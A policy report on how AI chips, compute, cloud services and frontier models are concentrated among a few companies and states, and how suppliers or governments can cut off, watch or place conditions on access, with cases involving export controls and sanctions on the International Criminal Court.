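# Concentration of AI and cloud power in a few companies and states, and its effects on global security

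## Who controls the chips, data centers and models that AI needs

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialized computer chips. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of these chips at once, and they need more chips to answer users' requests. This processing capacity, most of it AI chips in data centers, is called compute. A few companies design and manufacture the chips, a few others own most of the data centers, and not many more build the leading models. Most of these companies are under US or Chinese jurisdiction, though some of the hardest to replace are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

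Concentration is common in technology industries, but in AI it has become a matter of international security. Governments regard AI as a source of military and economic strength, and a government with authority over a supplier may be able to decide who else it supplies. Analysts disagree about the consequences. Some expect dependence on foreign suppliers to create distrust and push states into rival digital camps. Others argue that a few holders are easier to watch and restrain than many, and a third group thinks the companies are the larger danger. All of them start from figures about who holds what, and those figures depend heavily on what is counted.

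### The AI stack, from the machines up

The AI stack is the set of layers AI depends on: chip-making equipment, chips, data centers and cloud services, models, and applications. Concentration here means the share of a layer that its largest owners, countries or locations hold.

Chipmaking depends on lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the world's AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, although the company is investing heavily in Arizona and also in Japan and Germany.

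An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Three companies make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package, using a process called CoWoS. The chip is useless without this step, and packaging capacity is short. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, by value, in 2025. Any other company or country that wanted to build its own AI chips had to compete for the rest.

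Nvidia leads the five largest designers of AI chips, which together had shipped about 20 million by the end of 2025. It accounted for about half of those chips and over 66 percent of their computing capacity. Google came second, mostly with its tensor processing units (TPUs), which it runs in its own data centers. Huawei, the Chinese designer in the group, made about 6 percent of the chips sold in 2025; US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Nvidia's position also depends on software. Programmers write for its chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own platform, and code tuned for CUDA needs rework before it runs well on a rival's hardware.

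To compare such different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses specifications on paper, so real performance differs, and most of Epoch's 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Still, the estimates are precise enough to show large changes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put TPU shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. Google's entire stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was a little under 4 million. If Nvidia's share falls, growth in TPU shipments is the most likely cause, and it would benefit Google, which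 already owns more AI compute than any other company.

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run cloud data centers on a global scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), although Meta has no cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that the five together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, less than any of the top American hyperscalers.

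The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. If the median is right, Chinese companies' real share of the world's compute was probably nearer 8 percent than 5.

AI compute is concentrated in a few locations as well as among a few owners. The 86 sites tracked in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute.

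OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies, develop the strongest frontier models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time. Chinese developers are some months behind in ability, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without its maker's permission. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones in June. In October, Epoch found a gap of six to seven months for cyber skills alone, with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai leading the open-weight group.

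On this evidence, the model layer looks like the part of the stack most open to competition, but less so given who owns the computers that models run on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceXAI, a competing developer. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a customer can choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

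According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Google and Meta use much of theirs to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A hyperscaler's share of world compute therefore indicates how much it could devote to frontier AI, but only roughly how much it does.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest firms, usually the top three, four or five. It is easy to grasp, but it gives the same result whether one firm has nearly all of that share or the firms split it evenly. Economists therefore also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in the market:

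H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

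Cloud services make a convenient example, because Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates the shares every quarter. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave Amazon 29 percent of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 and Google 13. A year later, as Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported from Synergy's new data, the market had reached $168 billion a quarter, Amazon had lost three points and Google had gained three. Microsoft had also lost some share, so 20 percent is a ceiling for it. The three largest terms of the index are then

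26² + 20² + 16² = 676 + 400 + 256 = 1,332.

The other providers share the remaining 38 percent. If none of them has more than 5 percent, the squares of their shares add at most 5 × 38 = 190 to the index. The index is therefore roughly 1,300 to 1,500, which is moderate concentration.

CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) put the three companies' combined share at 67 percent a quarter earlier, compared with 62 percent here. Synergy may have revised its base or defined the market differently. Adding all five missing points to Microsoft's share would raise the index to about 1,700 at most, which would not change the classification.

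The same calculation works roughly for other layers. Where only some shares are public, the table gives the lowest value consistent with them.

| Layer | Main holders | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3,333 or more, if the three make all of it |
| AI chips, by capacity in use at end of 2025 | Nvidia, over 66% | 4,356 or more |
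| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Five US hyperscalers, 71% | about 1,150 or more |
| Cloud services, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | about 1,300 to 1,500 |

The cloud market is reasonably competitive by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard antitrust measure of market concentration. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete hard for customers, and a business that dislikes one of them can move to another. But a ministry in Paris or Delhi that worries about a decision in Washington has reason to treat the three as a single supplier, because the US government has authority over all of them. Their combined 62% market share would then add 62² = 3,844 to the index, before counting any other supplier.

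The index also does not measure how hard a supplier is to replace. A chokepoint is a supply with few or no substitutes, whose controller can deny it to others. ASML controls one. Whether a cloud provider with a quarter of the market does too depends on how quickly its customers could leave.

### One data center in France

Suppose that Microsoft owns a data center near Paris and has filled it with Nvidia chips. Whose compute is it?

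In *人工智能计算主权* (*AI compute sovereignty*), researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities ask three questions about a country's compute: how much of it is on the country's territory, what nationality its owners are, and what nationality the chip vendors are. A fourth question is which law binds the owners.

The data center is French by location. It draws power from the French grid, French and EU authorities can inspect it, and it would be counted in France's total in a census of sites.

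By ownership it is American. Epoch's ownership estimates would credit the chips to Microsoft even if a French startup rented every one of them.

A data center in France that runs on Nvidia chips depends on an American vendor, Taiwanese fabrication and probably Korean memory. France could seize the building, but it would still need a foreign supplier to replace the chips when they wore out.

Microsoft's data centers in France are subject to both French and American law, because the company must obey American law wherever it operates. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, cites the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows American law enforcement agencies to demand data from American companies regardless of where the data center is. The paper adds that China's National Intelligence Law may similarly apply abroad.

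A government that pays for data centers on its own soil changes only where they are. If a French company such as OVHcloud owned them, much of the legal exposure would also become French, but the chips would still be American. "Sovereign compute" can mean any of these arrangements, so anyone using the term needs to say which one they mean.

### A census of the cloud

Lehdonvirta and his coauthors made the first systematic attempt to map AI compute by location. In October 2023 they listed every cloud region offered by three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centers in one area, and customers must choose a region when they rent capacity. For each region, they recorded which Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) customers could rent: the H100 (the newest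 at the time), the A100 (from 2020), the V100 (from 2017), or two versions that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

Researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of these, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. But the United States led in newer chips. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and the ninth was in the Netherlands, while most Chinese regions offered the older V100.

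Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best chip available in each. Besides the two leaders, 15 countries had A100s or H100s, which are good enough to train serious models. They called this group the Compute North. It includes France, Japan, Britain and India, the only member from the Global South. Another 13 countries, the Compute South, had only V100s, which are adequate for running finished models but slow for training new ones. This group includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, as well as Switzerland and Taiwan. All other countries are in the Compute Desert, with no public cloud GPUs. Although Taiwan makes nearly all the world's AI chips, it had only one GPU region, with six-year-old chips, so a country's position in one layer is a poor guide to its position in another.

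The researchers acknowledge that their method is weak because it counts each region once, whether it holds a few hundred GPUs or a hundred thousand. They interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers. None could or would give quantities, but they generally agreed that American regions were likely to be larger. The census also left out Google's TPUs and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. All three gaps probably make the American lead look smaller than it was.

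The OECD has since produced its own version of the count, covering nine providers that account for over 70 percent of world spending on public cloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that a later Oxford count found 225 cloud regions. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those countries were equipped for training. The earlier count found 17 countries equipped for training, including the United States and China. Some of the increase must come from the later count's wider coverage, so it is weak evidence that training capacity is spreading.

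### Where the 90 percent comes from

In early 2025, American machines made up about 75 percent of the total performance in a database of AI supercomputers, and Chinese machines about 15 percent. Epoch AI researchers compiled the database from public information on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It is the source of the claim, common in policy debates, that the United States and China hold 90 percent of the world's AI compute.

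The 90 percent figure is a share of the known large machines, counted by location. The database captured only a minority of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, perhaps a tenth to a fifth, and was more likely to include machines whose owners sought publicity. Its coverage of China is the weakest. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch's data on clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems in a country that discloses little.

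Some people also use the figure for the share of the world's AI data centers that American and Chinese companies operate, wherever those data centers are. The 2023 cloud census cannot test that claim because it covered only six providers, all of them American or Chinese. It found 49 of the 101 GPU regions, just under half, in the two countries. The World Economic Forum's *AI geopolitics and data centres in the age of technological rivalry* (2025) reports that the United States has about 51 percent of the world's data centers, but this is a count of buildings, most of which have little to do with AI.

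In October 2026, Epoch used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips had ended up since 2022. About 72 percent of the computing power went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes for itself. This estimate is better than the older one from the supercomputer database because it does not depend on which systems become public, though customs data are less reliable for chips that someone has deliberately mislabeled or rerouted. The United States is well ahead of China in both sources, with five times as much computing power in the database and seven times as much in the customs estimate.

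### Why these markets concentrate

High fixed costs are one reason a few companies control the computing that AI needs. A developer of frontier models must pay for chips, memory, networking, power, cooling, engineers and many experiments before it sells anything. Marciniak describes how the advantage then accumulates: compute makes better models possible, the models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. A cluster must also be kept in heavy use to recover its cost, which favors companies that can fill it with their own work or rent it to many customers.

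Experience matters as much as money in chip manufacturing. The work is done close to the scale of single atoms, and a plant that has run a process for years gets more working chips from each wafer than a newcomer does. Rivals cannot simply buy that know-how, which is why even very rich companies have TSMC make the chips they design.

Software makes it hard for customers to switch suppliers. CUDA does this for Nvidia, and cloud services do it for their providers. Customers who have fitted their data, security procedures and staff training to one cloud provider find it expensive to move. Marciniak argues this from a review of existing literature and does not measure the costs, which surely vary, since moving a website is much easier than moving a hospital system.

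Control also depends on access to capital. Hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and total spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Few governments, let alone startups, could match that.

The experts whom Lehdonvirta's team interviewed offered two explanations for why the strongest clusters are in the United States. New chips may reach the American market first and spread later, in which case the gap should close. Alternatively, the early lead may sustain itself. Cloud companies put their biggest clusters near the first large AI developers, who were American, and developers elsewhere could easily send training jobs there because distance has little effect on training. Distance matters more when running a model for users, because delay annoys them, which would explain why the older chips were more evenly spread. The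 customs estimate favors the second explanation, since more countries may have some training capacity than in 2023, but most of the volume has gone to the United States.

### A fast-growing total

These are all shares of a fast-growing total. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023 it grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

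According to a November estimate, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times over a year, while its capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times. Newer chips are disproportionately good at this work, so a country with aging chips falls behind faster than a count of raw operations would indicate.

When the world's total compute grows to 2.6 times its size in a year, over 60 percent of the compute at the end of that year is less than a year old. A country that started the year with 10 percent of the total and bought nothing would end it with less than 4 percent, even if it kept all its chips.

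## How a supplier or its government can cut off, watch or condition access

Whoever can stop a country from buying new chips has power over it. AI suppliers, and the governments with authority over them, can cut customers off, read what they store or send, or set conditions for continued access. Economists described the logic of such threats long before data centers existed.

### Hirschman on dependence

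Albert Hirschman, a German-born economist who fled Europe during the Second World War, published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. Eichengreen recalls that the book received almost no attention. In it, Hirschman devised an early version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how much a country's trade depended on a few partners.

When two countries trade, both gain, and either can threaten to stop. The threat is strongest when it comes from the country that would lose less. Hirschman called this the influence effect. Its strength depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard that trade would be to replace. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for little over 1 percent of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria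 far more than Germany.

Liu and Yang (2025) developed a measure of how much pressure each country can exert by threatening to disrupt trade. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Countries also build up this power when relations worsen, before an expected dispute. The American result may seem at odds with the chip controls because the measure concerns trade, while much of Washington's power over AI comes from its authority over companies, wherever they do business.

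### Why networks form hubs

Hirschman thought mainly about pairs of countries, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) looked at whole networks. Their theory of weaponized interdependence describes how whoever controls a network's central points can use that control to watch or coerce those who depend on the network.

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A hub is a node with far more ties than most. In the standard model of how hubs arise, newcomers prefer nodes that already have many ties, and the chance that a newcomer links to node i is

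P(i) = kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

where k is the number of ties each node already has. A node with 50 ties is 25 times as likely to attract the newcomer as a node with 2, and each new tie widens the gap. Farrell and Newman add other causes. Many services become more useful as more people join, and central firms learn more because more business passes through them. Once a hub exists, a rival has to persuade many users to move at the same time.

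Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from what is now Citibank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries by 2016. The banks wanted cheap, secure messages, but governments could use the system for other purposes.

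The AI stack only partly fits this model. Fixed costs and manufacturing experience explain the positions of ASML and TSMC better than the number of their connections to other firms does. But Farrell and Newman already listed cloud providers among the internet's hubs, and a customer with no alternative supplier is exposed regardless of how its supplier became dominant.

### The panopticon and chokepoint effects

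A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could watch every inmate. The state can also deny others the use of the hub or penalize them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

Governments have used SWIFT, the messaging network for international bank payments, both to watch transactions and to cut off access. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena, which was easier because SWIFT kept a duplicate data center in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

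To use a hub to watch others or cut them off, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use that authority. Europe had authority over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and Farrell and Newman doubt that it would have acted against Iran without American prodding. Where several states share authority over a hub, they may also have to agree, but not always. In 2018 SWIFT removed the Iranian banks again after the United States threatened it with sanctions, even though the EU objected.

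The United States monitored internet traffic but seldom cut off access. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said of the traffic that passes through American companies, "This is a home game for us." Successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests, and Farrell and Newman judged that Washington lacked the institutions to make technology companies exclude foreigners. That judgment now looks weaker. American sanctions already applied to technology companies in 2019, with exceptions meant to keep people in countries such as Iran online. Much of what has changed since then is the government's willingness to use those sanctions.

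### Refusing to sell chips and machines

The US Commerce Department decides who may buy advanced chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It does this through export controls, which require a government license before goods, software or technical access go to foreign countries or persons. These controls are easiest to apply to chips shipped from the United States, but few AI chips are shipped from there.

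The department relies on the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant that depends on equipment derived from them, as practically every advanced chip plant does. TSMC may therefore need an American license to make a chip in Taiwan for a customer in China. The department applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced AI chips in 2022. A separate test covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25 percent by value.

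The US Commerce Department can impose a license requirement immediately by writing to a single company, as it did in April 2025 with the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

An ally of the United States may control access to a key technology, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines. The Dutch government licenses the company's exports and has never let it ship an EUV machine to China. The United States also claims authority over these exports because the machines contain American technology. But when it widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls.

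A country under such controls keeps the chips it already has. It can also stockpile more before the rules tighten, rent computing capacity abroad, smuggle chips in, or build a substitute.

### Closing a cloud account or a model

A cloud provider or model developer can refuse a customer without any government order. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after The Guardian reported on the unit's surveillance of Palestinians. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the report, before Microsoft acted. It reportedly planned to use Amazon instead. One large cloud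 provider acting alone has little leverage, at least over a customer with that much skill and warning.

A government order can bind all American providers at once, but export law is hard to apply to remote access. Renting a chip in Virginia from abroad moves no chip across a border, and the Commerce Department has generally treated rented computing as a service rather than an export. In May 2025, however, the department warned that a provider may need a license if it knows a customer will train a model for certain military or weapons uses.

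US export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a US permanent resident. Using a model does not give someone its trained parameters, so this rule alone does not bar foreign users, but a government could issue an order that does. A provider that could not check its users' citizenship would then have to block everyone, including Americans.

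Blocking access to a closed model is the fastest way to cut off a user. Every request goes to the developer's servers, so a cut-off can be complete within minutes, and users have no copy of the model to fall back on. A US order took two models offline worldwide in June 2026. A user who had downloaded an open-weight model would keep it but would still need to find chips to run it on.

### Reading what customers store

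The CLOUD Act applies to any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", including data that American companies store abroad. It settled a dispute over whether an American warrant covered emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Police and prosecutors still need a warrant, subpoena or court order, depending on the kind of data. The provider can contest a demand, and the act gives it a specific ground for doing so if disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. A court can forbid the provider from telling the customer about the demand.

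Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress must periodically renew, lets intelligence agencies, rather than the police, collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. A special court approves the general procedures, normally once a year, and the government then directs providers to supply the data. PRISM, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, collects data this way. A provider can challenge a directive before the special court, but the person under surveillance will ordinarily never know about it.

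Encryption is the customer's best defense, because a provider without the key can disclose only scrambled data. It works well for stored files but poorly for AI, because a model normally has to process its input in readable form. A ministry that sends documents to a foreign chatbot therefore exposes them more than if it had stored them in an encrypted archive.

### Sanctions and licenses

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a US president declare an emergency and forbid Americans to deal with named people or organizations. The Treasury then publishes the names, and the ban starts at once. American companies must freeze the target's property and stop serving it. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, on the website Justice Info, puts the maximum criminal penalty at 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Because the penalties are so high and terms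 such as "material support" are so broad, a cautious company may drop more customers than the law requires, which lawyers call overcompliance.

The Treasury can license some dealings despite a ban, in which case access continues at the government's discretion. A target can sue, ask for a license, or look for suppliers outside the United States, although a foreign company with American business may also be wary of supplying it.

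### Withheld updates and remote switches

Software keeps working after its supplier stops security updates, but attackers find new holes that nobody fixes. Machinery that needs skilled upkeep also deteriorates without support. Since October 2022, US rules have required Americans to get a license before they support advanced chip plants in China, and American equipment makers pulled engineers out within days. A supplier can act even faster if its product has to check in before it will run, because it can disable the product remotely. An isolated copy can't be disabled this way, but it still becomes less secure without updates.

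European customers have asked for protection against both. Microsoft promised to fight any order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, and to arrange for continuity if it lost (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*). Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reports one such arrangement, made in November, in which the German software company SAP agreed to keep Microsoft's services running for government customers of its Delos Cloud in an emergency, including sanctions. If Microsoft could not send updates, SAP's copy would become outdated, so the arrangement gives those governments time to switch providers but does not make them independent of Microsoft.

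### China's levers

China processes over 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, missiles and many chipmaking machines. In April 2025 its Ministry of Commerce began to require export licenses for seven of them under a 2020 export control law. Officials have up to 45 working days to decide on an application, so delay alone can disrupt buyers' supplies. By May, Ford had to idle a plant in Chicago for lack of magnets.

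In October 2025 the ministry copied the American approach to foreign-made goods. It announced that some products made outside China would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, and that it would review applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. A month later China suspended these rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. China's license requirements from April stayed in force.

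China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when security agencies request data, and they may not give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A company that operates in both countries could receive an American demand that Chinese law forbids it to meet. American providers can challenge their government's orders in court, and sometimes do, but a Chinese company has no realistic way to challenge its security services.

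Foreigners can avoid these laws by not using Chinese cloud providers, and many can still use Chinese AI by running open-weight models elsewhere. A model running on a computer in Brazil sends no data to China unless someone sets it up to, and its developer cannot take it back. China therefore has less leverage through its AI models than through its supply of metals.

### The prosecutor's email

On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister a few months earlier. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press article published that May, cites court staff who said that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft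 did not respond to Quell's request for comment.

Two weeks later Microsoft (2025) said that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." It added that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that Brad Smith repeated the denial to journalists. Satariano and Smialek (2025) then wrote in The New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the official's account. Microsoft told them that it had made the decision in consultation with the court and had since changed its policy.

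These accounts conflict less than the headlines did. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, while the Associated Press had reported that it cut off one man. All sides agree that Khan lost his account because of the sanctions, but it remains unclear whether Microsoft would have acted if the court had objected. The Times version fits the other evidence best, though which version is right matters more for Microsoft's reputation than for the court's dependence. Any American company that kept serving Khan risked prosecution, regardless of who closed the account.

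The court also relied on US companies to handle evidence. Its prosecutors were building an evidence system with Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture, and they stored and analyzed evidence with software from companies in Chicago and Boston. Herman von Hebel, who became the court's registrar in 2013, told Justice Info that the nationality of suppliers was not a topic at the time. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned ten more of the court's judges and prosecutors. Work slowed while staff tried to determine what the sanctions allowed, but investigations continued. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

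A year later, on October 9, 2026, the United States put sanctions on the entire International Criminal Court and gave American businesses six months to end their ties with it, according to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026). Reports disagree on what this meant for the court's software. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), from Finland, reported that the sanctions block Microsoft's services. But *October 9, 2026* (2026), from Mr. Sanctions, a blog that tracks Treasury notices, lists a license issued the same day for telecommunications and enterprise software. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), which relayed a Dutch newspaper's report, said the license lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, with no end date.

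Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the license's title supports its report. The six-month deadline probably covers other dealings. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) had reported in September that Microsoft no longer worked with the International Criminal Court, which is hard to reconcile with a software license two weeks later. If the license is as broad as the Dutch paper found, the court can keep its American software for as long as the US Treasury permits it. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them and the executive order behind those sanctions.

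### Where leverage runs out

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept as a way to gain "a bargaining advantage", which is much less than getting the outcome one wants. Khan, for example, changed his email provider, and the court continued its investigations.

Leverage also tends to shrink with use. Farrell and Newman expected that targets, and states that feared becoming targets, would isolate themselves or build alternatives. They point to the American ban on supplies to the Chinese telecom company ZTE in 2018, after which Beijing reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. How quickly leverage shrinks depends on the product. Oil has many sellers and so offers no single point of control. By contrast, China still does nearly all the processing of rare earths, although Japan, the United States and the EU began to look for other suppliers after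 its exports to Japan fell in 2010, during a dispute over islands. EUV machines may be equally hard to replace. The court's move to openDesk suggests that an office suite is much easier to replace, although replacing the court's evidence system will take longer.

An older school of thought holds that interdependence restrains both sides. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks have several hubs and that lopsided dependence should even out with time. Farrell and Newman reply that the networks they studied became more centralized. Both arguments are partly right about AI. The layers have become no less concentrated, but different states control different ones. The United States can deny China Nvidia's chips, yet Nvidia needs Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, and American manufacturers need Chinese magnets. Keohane and Nye would have predicted the truce of November 2025,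 in which the United States and China each suspended a control.

Drezner has argued that the United States would most plausibly lose its leverage if its allies concluded that it was abusing its power and defected. Farrell and Newman agree, because European allies control important nodes in global economic networks or could build credible alternatives. In AI, the most important such ally is the Netherlands, because American controls on chipmaking depend on Dutch export licensing for machines that no American company can make.

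## The case that concentration breeds distrust and rival blocs

A country that relies on foreign compute can never be certain that the supply will continue. One view of AI concentration holds that this uncertainty does lasting damage even if nobody is ever cut off. The argument is that concentration gives a few suppliers and their governments leverage, and dependent states cannot verify that nobody will use it. These states therefore hedge by paying in advance for a substitute, so that a later cut-off would do less harm. Suppliers see their leverage fading and tighten control while they can. Standards and supply chains then split between rival groups of states. These groups have less contact and know less about each other, which makes crises between them harder to manage.

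Most people who hold this view argue for only part of the chain, and some parts are much better supported than others.

### Who holds this view

Rakotoarimanga (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Compute Concentration and Systemic Risk in the Digital Economy*, and expects fear of being cut off to push states into building their own clouds. Rules would then diverge by region, and the digital economy would eventually split into separate systems aligned with geopolitical blocs. A rival might see a national cloud "not as a defensive resilience measure, but as preparation for offensive digital decoupling". These are forecasts, and the paper gives no example of a government misreading a national cloud in this way.

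European officials worry about relying on technology from the United States, an ally. On June 3, 2026, the European Commission announced measures for chips, cloud services and AI, which PYMNTS's *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Plan to Reduce Reliance on US Providers* (2026) described as a strategy to depend less on American technology companies. The aim is digital sovereignty, a state's ability to run and govern the digital systems it depends on without another state's permission. The announcement came before the US order that took two AI models offline later that month, so the order cannot have caused it. In July, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen, warned that Europe could lose access to American AI, according to RIA Novosti, a Russian state agency that has an interest in publicizing transatlantic quarrels. By November, members of the European Parliament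 were also pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

Scholars from middle powers (states with real economic or technical weight that do not lead in frontier AI) put more stress on the terms of access. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, describes compute as "a switch that someone, somewhere, has their hand on". A state can align with Washington in return for chips, but its access will then depend on future American foreign policy. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, ask the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of access to compute, data, models and platforms. They work in Brazil, Japan, South Africa, India, Europe and the United States, so the worry extends beyond America's rivals.

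### China's official position

China's government has objected to AI monopolies and exclusion since October 2023, when the United States first tightened its chip controls. That month, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out a Global AI Governance Initiative, which asserted that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The initiative opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

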